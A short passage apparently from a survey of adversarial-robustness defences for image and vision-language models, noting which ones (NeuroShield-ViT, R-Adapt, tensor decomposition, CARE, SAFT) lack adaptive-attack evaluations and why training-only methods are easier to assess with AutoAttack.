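No one has published results against adaptive attacks for NeuroShield-ViT, R-Adapt, tensor decomposition, CARE or the simpler defences that subtract a direction inside the language model. Such tests would be easy to run on NeuroShield-ViT and R-Adapt. Tensor decomposition would take more work because it fits each approximation in up to 50 iterations from a random start, so a tester would have to average over many starts and perhaps approximate the fitting.

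Methods that choose layers or weights only during training are easier to assess. They produce an ordinary network with no extra steps at test time, so running AutoAttack on that network tests the whole defence. SAFT's AutoAttack score is therefore stronger evidence of robustness than R-Adapt's higher scores, although SAFT's score comes from a classifier of small images rather than CLIP.
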